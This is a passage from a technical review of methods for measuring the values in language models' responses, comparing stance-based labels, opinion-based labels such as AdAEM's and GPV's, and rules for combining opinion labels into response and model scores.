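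The researchers split long texts into segments and have GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each segment into perceptions. The instructions explain what values are and include examples. Each perception should express a value, describe the person being measured, make only one point, and be understandable without the rest of the text. Together, the perceptions should cover everything in the text that is relevant to values.

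A second model then scores the perceptions. This is ValueLlama, a version of the small language model Llama 3 8B that the researchers fine-tuned for the purpose. It first estimates the probability that a perception is relevant to a value. If this is above 0.5, it estimates the probabilities that the perception supports the value, opposes it or is neutral. When support or opposition is the most likely of the three, the score is

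score = P(support) − P(oppose)

When neutral is the most likely label, the perception receives no score for that value. The final score for a value is the average of the scores it received across perceptions.

Suppose a response contains three perceptions relevant to self-direction. ValueLlama gives the first a 0.9 probability of support and 0.1 of opposition, so its score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The second has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, so its score is −0.5. The third is neutral and is left out of the average. The response's score for self-direction is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.15. Counting the neutral perception as zero would reduce it to 0.10.

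Unlike *AdAEM*'s labels, these scores distinguish support for a value from opposition to it. But they measure ValueLlama's confidence in its classification, not how much the writer cares about the value. An average near zero can also be ambiguous, since it may come from strong support and strong opposition cancelling out, or from several perceptions that were hard for ValueLlama to classify.

### Requested or extracted

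*AdAEM*'s fixed format makes models easier to compare because each one gives three opinions. In ordinary prose, the number varies widely. *More Is Not More* (Qiyang Yao, 2026) measured the diversity of models' opinions by extracting them from answers to 100 open-ended questions. With no special instructions, models gave an average of about 17 opinions per answer (338 per question across 20 answers). When they played characters with detailed biographies, the average fell to about 10 (204 per question).

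At 17 opinions per answer, *AdAEM*'s labelling step would require 170 judgements instead of 30. A model that writes long answers would also have many more chances to receive each label than one that writes short answers. Asking every model for three opinions removes that advantage.

The drawback is that the format changes what the model writes. A model that would normally give one reason has to add two more, the last of which may be there only to complete the list, and a model that would normally make 17 points has to discard most of them. *ValueBench* objects to questionnaires because people seldom talk to chatbots that way, and the objection applies to some extent here too. Unlike a rating scale, though, *AdAEM* lets the model choose its own reasons.

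Extraction avoids this problem and can use responses collected for other purposes. In one test, for instance, GPV measured values in responses to 100 prompts from a safety dataset. But the labels then depend on what a model classifies as an opinion.

Yao defines an opinion as a judgement, stance or value claim that others could agree or disagree with, and instructs the extracting model to leave out factual statements and practical advice. Leaving these out makes sense for measuring diversity of opinion but would be risky for labelling values. For example, "Tired drivers cause accidents" is a factual statement, but it may be a response's only appeal to security. Removing it would leave the conclusion without the reason that reveals the value.

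The extracting model also has to rewrite sentences so that they stand alone. "For some workers, having a choice might matter more than rest" could become the much stronger claim "Choice matters more than rest". If a balanced response contains the sentence "Supporters argue that people should decide for themselves", dropping the first three words turns a reported view into the responding model's own. GPV requires that a perception describe the person being measured, which is meant to prevent this. *AdAEM* makes attribution easier by asking for the model's own key points, though a model with a neutral stance may still list arguments from both sides.

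Careful extraction can be quite consistent. When Yao ran the extraction three times on the same content, the sets of opinions had an average overlap of 0.95, where 1 means identical sets. Human annotators accepted 98% of a sample of 398 extracted opinions, but that figure measures precision and doesn't count opinions the extractor missed. For value labelling, a missed opinion may be the only one that expressed a particular value.

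### The same responses under both procedures

To label the three short responses to the overtime question by stance, a researcher first has to link the question to a value. Self-direction is a natural choice, with yes as an endorsement, because lifting the limit gives people more freedom to decide. The two procedures would then probably give these results:

| Response | Stance score for self-direction | *AdAEM*'s labels |
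|---|---|---|
| A: Yes, people should choose for themselves | Near 10 | Self-direction |
| B: Yes, the country needs the output to stay safe | Near 10 | Security |
| C: No, workers should control their own time | Near 0 | Self-direction |

The stance score is reasonable for A but wrong for B and C. B scores near the maximum for a value it never mentions, while C scores near 0 for the value it defends. Linking the question to security instead wouldn't fix this. A researcher would probably treat "yes" as a rejection of security, because the limit protects workers from exhaustion, so B would score near 0 for security even though security is the only reason it gives.

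The error is smaller when the question is closely related to the value. For example, a yes to "Should I make my own decisions?" has few explanations unrelated to self-direction. Averaging over several such questions reduces the effect of an odd answer. Questions about public policy are much less suitable, because people with the same values often disagree about which policy serves those values.

*AdAEM*'s labels distinguish A from B and show what A and C share. But GPT-4o could still give C the same self-direction label as the earlier response "No, because people who set their own hours will work themselves sick", which argues against leaving the choice to workers.

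Adding the stance back wouldn't separate the two responses, since both answer no. The classifier needs to record whether a response supports or opposes the value, as GPV does. ValueLlama should give C a positive score for self-direction and the other response a negative one, provided that the perceptions preserve each response's meaning. *AdAEM* could do the same by asking GPT-4o, after each "Yes", whether the opinion supports or opposes the value. For a response with three "Yes" answers, that would raise the number of judgements from 30 to 33.

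## Whether reasons reveal values better than stances

*AdAEM*'s researchers ask every model for a stance but ignore it when they assign value labels, on the grounds that values are "more saliently reflected in opinions". They don't develop this into an argument. Spelled out, it would go roughly like this:

1. Responses can take the same stance for the sake of different values.
2. The reason for a stance shows which value is at work.
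3. A model's reasons reflect its own inclinations, not the question or the requested format.
4. So anyone who wants to know a model's values should label its reasons and not its stance.

Evidence that stances are a poor guide to values doesn't show that reasons are a better one, because reasons could be just as poor.

### The work cited for the claim

The only work *AdAEM* cites in support is Sobel's *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (2019), which addresses a different question: whether people's likes and preferences can give them reasons to act. His first example is a woman who loves Lagavulin whisky. It seems obvious that she has a reason to choose it over a whisky she likes less. Sobel argues that her liking can be what gives her this reason, at least in matters of taste, though several prominent philosophers deny it.

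In Sobel's article, a "stance" is a favouring attitude, such as loving, wanting or preferring something, rather than a yes or no to a question. A "reason" is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, whether or not the person knows or states it. The objections Sobel sets out to answer are also about reasons in this sense. One is that people's preferences are too arbitrary to justify anything.

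Sobel's argument doesn't bear on whether a classifier learns more from a paragraph of reasons than from a yes or no, which is an empirical question about text. The citation therefore neither supports *AdAEM*'s claim nor counts against it.

*From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023), which is in *AdAEM*'s reference list, is more relevant. It cites two earlier works for the view that examining people's opinions is one way to reveal their values. That is a weaker claim than saying that opinions reveal values better than stances do.

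### One stance, different values

The evidence is strongest for the claim that one stance can serve different values. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments* (Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert, 2025) divides an argument into a conclusion (the proposal under discussion), a stance for or against it, and a premise that explains the stance. In one of its examples, the conclusion is that we should protect our privacy in the internet age, the stance is in favour, and the premise is that fraudsters could use leaked personal information to win people's trust. This premise appeals to security. Another supporter of privacy might say that people should decide for themselves what others know about them, which appeals to self-direction.

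People on opposite sides can also appeal to the same value. In *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes*, Kristiansen and Zanna (1994) describe their 1988 study of university students. The students gave their views on allowing nuclear weapons in Canada, then ranked 18 values, such as freedom and equality, by their relevance to the issue. Supporters and opponents both ranked a world at peace as the most relevant. Supporters may believe that the weapons keep the peace by deterring an attack, while opponents believe that peace depends on trust and cooperation between countries. Treating support for the weapons as a rejection of peace would therefore misrepresent the supporters' values.

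Still, a stance can make some values more likely than others. In a later study that Kristiansen and Zanna describe, students who valued national security more and peace less were more favourable to nuclear weapons.

Kang and colleagues used this kind of connection to predict stances from values. They took the value profiles of 54,763 people in a European survey, reduced them to 128 representative profiles, and fine-tuned a small language model on each. The models then answered survey questions on political, social and other issues, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had similar profiles. With answers scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.099, compared with 0.137 to 0.221 for models that were only given the profile in their prompt. The typical error was therefore about 0.31, so the connection is loose. Still, the result means that a stance carries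 some information about values, which *AdAEM*'s labels leave out.

### Reasons that justify an existing view

The reason someone gives for a view is a good guide to their values if those values led them to the view. But people may also adopt a view first and then look for values that make it respectable. Under Kristiansen and Zanna's value justification hypothesis, people with opposing attitudes appeal to different values to justify the attitudes they already hold. The psychologist Milton Rokeach had earlier suggested that people use values this way, for example by passing off an unkind remark to a friend as honesty.

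The 1988 study tried to separate the values students lived by from those they used in a debate. The students ranked the 18 values both by relevance to an issue and by importance as guiding principles in their own lives. Supporters of nuclear weapons considered national security more relevant than opponents did, and supporters of abortion on demand considered freedom more relevant than its opponents did. These differences remained after controlling for the importance of the values, so the students' general priorities couldn't fully explain them. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since a student might consider freedom relevant because of what they believe about abortion, without needing to defend their view.

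A 1991 study by Dickinson, which Kristiansen and Zanna also review, is closer to the labelling problem because the participants wrote out their reasons. Undergraduates recommended wage changes to make pay fair across seven jobs, then justified their recommendations. The recommendations were related to the students' own values. For instance, students who made more equitable recommendations placed more importance on equality. But the values they cited in their justifications were largely independent of their own priorities and came from the usual public arguments about wages.

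In that study, people's decisions were a better guide to their values than the reasons they wrote, the opposite of what *AdAEM* assumes. It was only one study, and Dickinson did not report whether students who cited a particular value tended to make particular recommendations. But it shows that the assumption can fail even when people explain their own decisions in their own words.

Kristiansen and Zanna explain value justification as a way of protecting self-esteem, which we need not assume a language model has. A model can still produce the standard public arguments for a position, since it has learned from a great deal of public debate. *AdAEM*'s prompt asks for the stance first, so the model has already written "yes", "no" or "neutral" when it starts on the reasons. Those reasons may have led to the stance, or they may just be arguments that fit it.

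An experiment by Kang and colleagues gives some evidence that a model can make a person's arguments without giving the person's answers. They sorted arguments by whether someone with a given value profile would make them, which required the person to give a high enough priority to every value the argument expressed. They then fine-tuned the small model LLaMA 7B to reproduce this sorting and had it complete a standard values questionnaire. Its mean squared error against the intended profile was 0.182, hardly better than the 0.189 of the original model with the profile and value definitions in its prompt. Fine-tuning on questions with the questionnaire's six answer options reduced the error to 0.053. Some of that improvement probably came from practice with the format, so the model probably learned more about values from the arguments than the gap suggests.

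Even a sincere reason can be hard to trace to a value. Senthilkumar and colleagues point out that the value behind an opinion may be implicit or specific to a context. Someone can also want one thing for the sake of another, as when supporters of nuclear weapons want national security because they think it brings peace. A classifier that labels "These weapons keep the country secure" as security correctly identifies the value in the sentence but misses peace, which matters most to such a writer.

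### Reasons that models repeat

If a model's reasons reflect its own inclinations, many of them should recur when the prompt changes. In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for such recurring justifications, which they call tropes. They had six models respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online political questionnaire, with 420 variations of the prompt. Most of the variations told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an 18-year-old or someone on the far right. Half of the prompts required the model to choose an option from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and the other half let it answer in any form.

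To find the tropes, the researchers split about 70,000 open answers into those that agreed with a statement and those that disagreed. Within each set, they grouped sentences with similar meanings, then discarded groups that had fewer than ten sentences or contained no justification. This left 584 tropes, such as the claim that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances and has medical benefits.

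Most of the tropes appeared in responses from at least two models, and many appeared under different political personas. On the statements about social values, 32 tropes appeared under the far-left, far-right and mainstream personas alike.

Wright and colleagues summarise this by saying that similar justifications recur "even with disparate stances". The disparate stances are differences in the models' overall political positions, which came from the multiple-choice answers. The researchers separated agreement from disagreement before they grouped the sentences, so their method couldn't have found models giving the same reason for opposite answers to the same statement. When the same trope appears under a far-left and a far-right persona, both sets of answers took the same side on that statement. The study therefore supports the idea that models reuse reasons across personas, but it doesn't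 show how much a reason adds once the stance is known.

It is also unclear where these reasons come from. If a model gives the same justification under different personas, the justification probably doesn't come from the persona. But if several models give it, it may come from the topic, since medical benefits are an obvious argument for legal marijuana. Training also seems to influence the reasons, because related models shared more tropes. For example, Llama 2 resembled Llama 3, and Mistral resembled Mixtral and Zephyr.

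Tropes also made up less than 4% of the sentences (20,597 of roughly 570,000). The other 96% may still contain recurring reasons, because the grouping was strict and would have missed a reason that a model gives often but words differently each time.

### What the question and the format contribute

Suppose a researcher asks a model, "Should the law limit overtime to stop exhausted drivers causing accidents?" Almost every response will discuss safety and could receive the label "security", whatever values the model tends to favour elsewhere, so the label would reflect the question more than the model.

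*AdAEM* deals with this problem when it generates the questions. Language models start from general topics and write more specific questions about them. A model then rewrites each question until its score stops improving by enough. The score is higher when the tested models give different opinions that express different values. It also includes a disentanglement term, which raises the score when the values in the answers differ from those in the question itself.

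The overtime question above already appeals to security. The disentanglement term adds little to the question's score if the answers only repeat that appeal, and more if they also bring up family income, ambition or personal freedom. The search therefore moves towards questions whose answers express values not already in the question.

This should reduce the number of questions that largely determine their own labels. It can't remove the problem, though, because the term affects which questions enter the test, not how GPT-4o labels the answers. If a model merely repeats a question's concern for safety, its answer still gets the label "security". The term is also only one part of the score, so a question that strongly steers answers towards one value can still be selected if it scores well on the other parts.

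A question can also draw out a value that it doesn't express. "Should night shifts at chemical plants be longer?" expresses none of the values on Schwartz's list, but most answers will mention accidents and so express security. The disentanglement term would therefore reward the question, though the rest of the score should count against it if all the models respond in the same way.

Comparing models on the same questions also helps. If a question leads every model to invoke security, it doesn't set any of them apart. But the comparison is biased if some models repeat a question's concerns more readily than others, because those models would appear to favor whatever values the questions raised.

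Asking a model for three points can produce padding. If a model opposes longer hours because of accidents, and mentions family life and the weekly day of rest only to complete the list, two of its three points did not affect its answer. A researcher could give less weight to the later points, but that would help only if the model can rank its own reasons correctly.

Stances also depend on the format, so this isn't an argument for labelling them instead. Wright and colleagues found that Llama 3 tended to agree with the statements when it had to choose an option, but disagreed, refused or took a neutral position more often in open answers. Telling Mixtral to answer as someone on the far left or far right moved its multiple-choice answers to that end of the political scale.

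### From reasoning to advice

If a reason shows which value is at work, the values in a model's reasoning should also appear in its final recommendation. Rakshit and colleagues examined this with 4,941 scenarios in which a person asks for advice. They removed explicit mentions of values from the scenarios, so the models had to infer which values were involved.

For each scenario, a model stated whether it would encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each value, then gave its advice twice, once immediately and once after writing out four steps of reasoning. *ValueJudge* labelled the reasoning as well as the advice. The researchers measured the match between the stated values and the advice with macro-F1, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for the 500 scenarios that all four models answered:

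| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Random labels would score about 0.3, so the models' stated values were somewhat related to their advice. But reasoning first made the match worse for three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", reasoning that looks principled but doesn't align a model's actions with its values.

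The scores probably make the mismatch look worse than it is. A model can sensibly say that it would encourage five values and then give advice that depends on only two of them. *ValueJudge* labels only the values that decide the recommendation, and the comparison treats the rest as neutral. The other three then count as mismatches even though the advice contradicts none of them. A second measure, the average distance between stated values and advice, was about 0.17 for GPT-4o's immediate advice on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to three or four of the ten values being off by one step, for example neutral instead of encouraged.

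The comparison between the reasoning and the advice is more relevant to opinion-based labelling. Stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. Security and universalism were more likely to appear in both. Some values, most often self-direction and security, appeared in the advice but not in the reasoning. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour socially acceptable values in final replies.

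Some of the missing values may simply be ones that the model considered in its reasoning and then set aside, as we would expect. A good adviser might think about someone's career prospects and conclude that their health matters more. A researcher who labelled that reasoning would still mark the response for achievement, even though the advice doesn't depend on achievement.

The researchers also tried to bring the models' advice closer to a target set of values. Rewriting the finished advice gave larger and more consistent gains than correcting the reasoning before the model wrote its advice. This is further evidence that the values in the reasoning have only limited influence on the advice.

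The study doesn't test *AdAEM*'s procedure directly, because *AdAEM* labels justifications that follow a stance, not reasoning that comes before advice. The study also doesn't compare reasons with stances as guides to a model's values. That would require labeling both in the same responses, then checking which labels better predict what the model chooses when values conflict in new situations.

### What the stance adds

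Reasons show which values a response brings into a discussion, but without the stance they may not show which values won. This matters because Schwartz's theory defines people's values partly by how they rank them. Two models can mention the same pair of values and rank them in opposite ways:

| Response | Values in the reasons | Stance on longer hours | Value that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose matters, but tired drivers kill, so keep the limit | Self-direction, security | No | Security |
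| Tired drivers are a danger, but freedom to choose matters more, so lift the limit | Self-direction, security | Yes | Self-direction |

*AdAEM* would probably give both responses the same two labels. The stance separates them, provided that we know which side each reason is on.

Balanced answers are common on contested issues, and the reasons in them may reveal values. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people acknowledged more of the points on both sides of an issue when it involved a conflict between two values they considered highly and equally important. A person's two-sided answer could therefore be a sign of a real conflict between values. Kristiansen and Zanna report that a later study of attitudes to nuclear weapons did not reproduce this result, perhaps because none of its participants ranked both peace and national security highly. A model's two-sided answer may reflect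 only training to cover both sides.

The stance is most informative when a response weighs values against each other and then favors one side. It is less useful for other responses. If a model gives three reasons for longer hours and none against, a researcher can't tell from its "yes" which reason mattered most. If its stance is neutral, no reason prevailed, and the researcher has only the labels on the opinions.

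### Labelling both

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers should supplement measurements of stances with an analysis of the text. For responses in *AdAEM*'s format, this would take little extra work, because each response already states its stance. A combined procedure could have four steps:

1. Record the stance.
2. Label the values in each opinion without showing the judge model the question or the stance, as *AdAEM* does now.
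3. For each value found, ask whether the opinion supports or opposes it.
4. Show the judge the question and ask which answer each opinion favours.

The last two steps collect different information. Recording which answer an opinion favours shows how the opinion relates to the stance, but it doesn't show the direction of each value, which the judge has to record separately.

For a response with three opinions and one value in each, the last step adds three judgements to the 33 needed for the values and their direction. A judge given everything at once may infer a value from the stance alone, although this method is simpler. Senthilkumar and colleagues use it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, putting the conclusion, stance and premise into a single sentence.

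Researchers could then report how often each model raises a value and how often its answers favor that value when the reasons conflict. A model that mentions freedom in most of its answers but usually favors safety would score high for self-direction on the first measure and low on the second.

Even a reason that supports the model's answer may not have affected it. A researcher can check by changing the facts the reason depends on. If a model opposes longer working hours and gives as its reason that tired drivers cause accidents, the researcher can ask again about office workers who travel home by train. If the model still opposes longer hours but gives a new reason, the risk of accidents probably didn't decide its answer.

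## Combining opinion labels into a label for the response

A judge model that labels three opinions from one response for ten values produces 30 yes/no answers. Comparing models requires one set of labels per response, so the researcher needs a rule for combining the answers.

### The union rule

*AdAEM*'s method of giving a response every label found on at least one of its opinions is called the union rule. Each opinion has a row of ten entries, one per value, with 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". If v1 is the row for the first opinion and L is the number of opinions (three in *AdAEM*), the row for the response is

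v = v1 ∨ v2 ∨ ... ∨ vL

The symbol ∨ means "or" and applies to each value separately. If one opinion appeals to self-direction, another to benevolence and another to security, the response's label has a 1 for each of these values and a 0 for the other seven.

The rule gives a response a value label if even one opinion appeals to that value, because the other opinions don't cancel the appeal. For example, a response that opposes longer hours because of accidents still appeals to safety if it then adds two points about pay. But the rule ignores repetition, so three opinions about accidents produce the same label as one.

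### How errors build up

Under the union rule, one false "Yes" is enough to mislabel a response. Suppose a response doesn't express tradition, and the classifier's false positive rate on a single opinion is f. It correctly answers "No" for one opinion with probability 1 − f. If its errors on different opinions are independent, it answers "No" for all of them with probability (1 − f)^L. The response therefore gets a false label for tradition with probability

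1 − (1 − f)^L

With an f of 0.07, chosen only for illustration, this probability rises quickly with the number of opinions:

| Opinions in the response | Probability of a false label for an absent value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% |
| 3 | 19.6% |
| 10 | 51.6% |
| 17 | 70.9% |

*More Is Not More* found an average of about 17 opinions in answers written without special instructions. Longer answers would thus appear to contain more values even if they didn't.

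*AdAEM* avoids this bias by asking every model for three opinions, but classification errors still make differences between models look smaller. Suppose one model appeals to tradition in 10% of its responses and another in 20%, always in only one of the three opinions, and the classifier detects 93% of the values present in an opinion. The union rule would label about 27% of the first model's responses and 34% of the second's, so the second model would appear to appeal to tradition only about a quarter more often, rather than twice as often.

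If the classifier gives probabilities, its builder can raise the threshold to compensate. To keep the false positive rate for a whole response at 7%, the rate per opinion has to fall to about 2.4% when the response contains three opinions and 0.7% when it contains ten. But with a higher threshold, the classifier misses more true cases.

Errors on the same response are probably correlated, because its opinions share a topic and a style. For example, GPT-4o might label any opinion about working hours as expressing achievement. If it made the same mistake on all three opinions or on none, the error rate for the response would stay at 7%. If the errors were partly correlated, the rate would be between 7% and 19.6%.

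### Why a majority vote loses true values

One remedy is to give a response a label only if at least two of its three opinions have it. With the same f and independent errors, this cuts the response's false positive rate from 19.6% to 1.4%.

Suppose a response expresses three of the ten values, each in a different opinion, and the classifier's sensitivity (recall) is again 0.93. The union rule then finds each expressed value 94% of the time. It misses a value only if the classifier overlooks it where it occurs (probability 0.07) and also makes no false detection of it in the other two opinions (probability 0.93 for each). The chance of a miss is therefore 0.07 × 0.93 × 0.93, or 6%.

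The majority rule finds each true value only 12.6% of the time. Each true value occurs in only one opinion, so it can get two votes only if the classifier also wrongly assigns it to another opinion.

| Rule | True values found, out of 3 | False labels | Share of assigned labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 2.82 | 1.37 | 67% |
| Two-of-three majority | 0.38 | 0.10 | 79% |
| Three judgements per opinion, then union | 2.96 | 0.29 | 91% |

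*Averages per response, assuming independent errors.*

The last row follows Poole and Jahanbakhsh in voting on repeated judgements of the same text. The three opinions are different texts, and a "No" for one is no evidence that another lacks the value. A researcher can therefore take a vote among three judgements of each opinion, then apply the union rule to the results. This takes 90 judgements per response instead of 30. Voting would help less if the three judgements shared mistakes, so three different judge models should work better than one model used three times.

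A majority rule works much better when more than one opinion in a response expresses the same value. If each true value occurs in two of the three opinions, the rule finds it 87% of the time. But *AdAEM*'s questions make this repetition less likely, because part of the score that guides its search for questions rises with the number of different values expressed across a response's opinions.

Correlated errors weaken the majority rule too. Suppose the classifier's false positive rate is 50% on one question in ten because of the topic, and 2.2% on the rest, so that the average is still 7%. The majority rule would then give a false positive rate of 5.1% for a whole response, more than three times the rate for independent errors. The union rule's rate would be 14.6%, which is still higher than the majority rule's but lower than it would be with independent errors.

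### Multiple-instance learning

Machine learning researchers have studied the same problem as multiple-instance learning, in which a model labels a set of items, called a bag, instead of each item, called an instance. For example, a bag might be an image and its instances the parts of the image. *Robust Multi-instance Learning with Stable Instances* (2019) states the standard assumption as a logical OR, where a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive and negative otherwise. If the bag is a response and the instances are its opinions, this is the union rule. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) covers bags that can have several labels, as a response can have several values.

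In multiple-instance learning, models usually learn from labels on whole bags of instances, without labels for the individual instances. *AdAEM* instead labels the opinions and calculates the response's label from them. The comparison is still useful because multiple-instance learning has alternative rules for cases where one positive instance isn't enough to make the bag positive.

The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) gives the example of detecting traffic jams in pictures of a road. Each car is a positive instance, but one car doesn't make a traffic jam. Similarly, one appeal to security shows that a response brings up security, but not that it is mainly about security.

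A simple alternative is to label a response positive if it has at least a set number of positive instances. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) treats the standard assumption as a special case of this rule, with a minimum of one. The two-of-three majority has a minimum of two.

Researchers can also use the share of positive instances. *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification* (2018), which predicts patients' outcomes from heart recordings, assumes that positive and negative bags differ in their percentage of positive instances, not in whether they contain any. For value labels, the share is the number of opinions with the label divided by the total number of opinions.

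False positives don't build up under this rule. If a value is absent, its expected share is 7% whether the response contains three opinions or 17. Over many responses, a researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can also correct for them:

true share = (observed share − f) / (sensitivity − f)

With the rates used above, an observed share of 35.7% corresponds to a true share of (0.357 − 0.07) / (0.93 − 0.07), or about 33%. The drawback is that length now has the opposite effect, because each opinion counts for less in a longer response. One appeal to security makes up a third of the opinions in a response with three, but only a tenth in a response with ten.

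Some opinions may also matter more than others. *Mapping the Internet* (2021) describes a version of multiple-instance learning in which each instance is weighted by its influence on the bag's label. Equal weights reproduce the share rule, and suitable unequal weights reproduce the union rule. *AdAEM*'s opinions are already in order of importance, so a researcher could give them weights of 3, 2 and 1. A value found only in the top opinion would then score 3/6 (0.5), and one found only in the last would score 1/6 (0.17). However, these weights are arbitrary and depend on the model's own ranking of its reasons.

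Other labels require a combination of evidence. According to the survey, a model has to find two kinds of evidence in the same image, such as sand and water, to recognise a beach. Similarly, a researcher looking for responses that discuss both security and self-direction can apply the union rule to each value and keep the responses that have both labels.

### Combining probabilities

If a classifier gives probabilities, they can be combined without first turning them into yes or no. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) compares ways of doing this for sound recordings, where a model estimates the probability of an event, such as a dog barking, at each moment and then for the whole recording. The simplest methods take the maximum or the average. Another, linear softmax, is a weighted average that uses the probabilities as weights, so high ones count for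 more. A model can also learn the weights, as *Hierarchical Pooling Structure for Weakly Labeled Sound Event Detection* (2019) describes, but for values this would require many responses with reliable labels.

Noisy-OR instead treats each opinion as a separate chance that the value is present:

P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) ... (1 − pL)

This is the formula for the build-up of errors, with a different probability for each opinion in place of f. If the probabilities are all 0 or 1, noisy-OR gives the same result as the union rule, as does the maximum. Otherwise, the methods can differ considerably:

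| Method | One clear appeal (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | Three weak hints (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Linear softmax | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the average misses the clear appeal. Noisy-OR detects it, but also assigns the label when there are only three hints, each below the threshold. This is reasonable if the hints are independent evidence and the probabilities are calibrated. If the same classifier error produces all three hints, noisy-OR counts that error three times.

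The choice between the maximum and noisy-OR also matters to anyone who trains a classifier on labels for whole responses and then uses it to find which opinion expresses a value. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained models on recordings whose labels did not mark when each sound occurred. Models that used the maximum could still locate speech sounds and other events, while models that used noisy-OR could not.

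*AdAEM* has only yes/no answers from GPT-4o, so these methods would require recording the probability of "Yes", much as Bhatia and colleagues did for stance labels.

### When opinions pull in opposite directions

All the rules so far combine labels for the presence of a value, so they can't show whether a response supports it. Suppose a response to the overtime question contains three opinions:

- Accidents: tired drivers kill people, so shifts need a limit.
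- Caution: the law already gives too much weight to safety.
- Family income: overtime pay helps parents provide for their children.

The opinion about accidents supports security, the one about caution opposes it, and the one about family income doesn't mention it.

Signed labels record whether each opinion supports a value (+1) or opposes it (−1), but the researcher still has to combine them. The method in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* averages signed scores, so support for a value and opposition to it can cancel out.

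Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2025), in *From Argumentation to Deliberation*, use a different rule. They represent an argument by its stance on each of many concepts. In a debate about banning hunting, for instance, an argument may support hunting for food but oppose trophy hunting. To create training data for one of their classifiers, they joined up to four short texts about the same subject and worked out a label for the result:

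- *In favour* if at least one text was in favour and none was against.
- *Against* if at least one text was against and none was in favour.
- *Neutral* if the set was neutral or balanced.
- Any other mixture received no label, and they dropped it.

One text in favour and one against would presumably count as balanced and therefore neutral. Two in favour and one against would be dropped.

A researcher can also apply the union rule twice, once to support and once to opposition. A response then gets one of four labels for each value: support, opposition, both or neither.

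The rules give very different results for security in the overtime response. The table assumes that the classifier estimates the probability that security is present as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for the three opinions.

| Rule | Result for security |
|---|---|
| Union | Present |
| Two-of-three majority | Present |
| Share of opinions | 0.67 |
| Weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 0.83 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.98 |
| Average of signed labels | 0 |
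| Rule of Plenz and colleagues | Neutral |
| Separate unions | Both support and opposition |

The rules based on presence make security look prominent. The signed average and the rule of Plenz and colleagues make the response look indifferent to security, although two of its three opinions are about it. Only the separate unions show that the response contains opinions both for and against security.

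Dropping responses that argue both sides of a value but lean one way makes sense for training data, since a classifier may learn little from a confusing example and researchers can easily make another. When researchers are measuring models, though, dropping these responses would remove more data from the models that write them more often.

Cancelling matters more when a model's opinions conflict more often. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* reports that 86.8% of 19,910 labels on single perceptions from language models were consistent with the same model's overall result for that value. This suggests that most of a model's perceptions about a value agree, though some consistency is inevitable because the overall result is an average of those perceptions.

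Plenz and colleagues also tested a form of cancelling when they compared pairs of arguments that took opposite stances on an issue. They averaged agreement over all the concepts, with or without subtracting disagreement. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, subtracting disagreement raised the score for detecting agreement from 0.55 to 0.60, but subtracting agreement lowered the score for detecting disagreement from 0.68 to 0.64. The differences are small and the test used only 50 arguments, but the results suggest that it's worth keeping the two counts separate if disagreement is what matters.

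Averaging is less sensitive to mistakes about direction. If all three opinions in a response support security and the classifier misreads one as opposition, the average falls from 1 to 0.33 but remains positive. With separate unions, the label would change from "support" to "both", and Plenz and colleagues' rule would drop the response.

GPT-4o, the best classifier that Plenz and colleagues tested, often labelled neutral stances as negative. Judge models can also disagree about direction, though *VALUEFLOW* found that they disagreed less when they ranked texts against one another than when they rated each one directly.

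Averaging intensity scores also gives strong statements more weight. On a scale from −2 to +2, like the one in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, a strong endorsement and a mild criticism would average (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, so the response would appear mildly supportive.

### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on what the researcher wants to know about a response:

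| Question | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Does it appeal to the value at all? | Union, with the same number of opinions from every model |
| Does the value recur? | Majority or another minimum count |
| How much of the response concerns the value? | Share of opinions |
| Does the value feature in the reasons the model ranks highest? | Weights by stated importance |
| Do several uncertain hints add up to an appeal? | Noisy-OR, with calibrated probabilities |
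| Does it support the value, oppose it or do both? | Separate unions for support and opposition |
| Which way does it lean overall? | Average of signed scores |

The union rule suits *AdAEM*'s three short opinions better than a majority rule, which would discard most values that appear only once. *AdAEM* calculates its final scores by comparing models across questions, and describes them as the priority a model gives to each value. But a union label can't show priority within a response.

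*Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* notes that it is generally difficult to know which assumption best fits a real task. For value labels, researchers could have people label a sample of whole responses, then check which rule comes closest to those labels. *AdAEM* tested its judge on single opinions, so that test provides no evidence about which rule fits best.

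## Turning labels into a score for a model

The simplest score for a model is the share of its responses that express a given value. If 3,000 of a model's 10,000 responses have the label "security", the model scores 30% for security. This score is easy to understand, and it doesn't depend on which other models the researcher tests.

A model's score depends on the classifier. Suppose three models each appeal to tradition and security equally often. The classifier labels tradition without error and finds every response that expresses security, but it also assigns security to 25% of the responses that don't express it.

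| Model | True share for each value | Measured share for tradition | Measured share for security |
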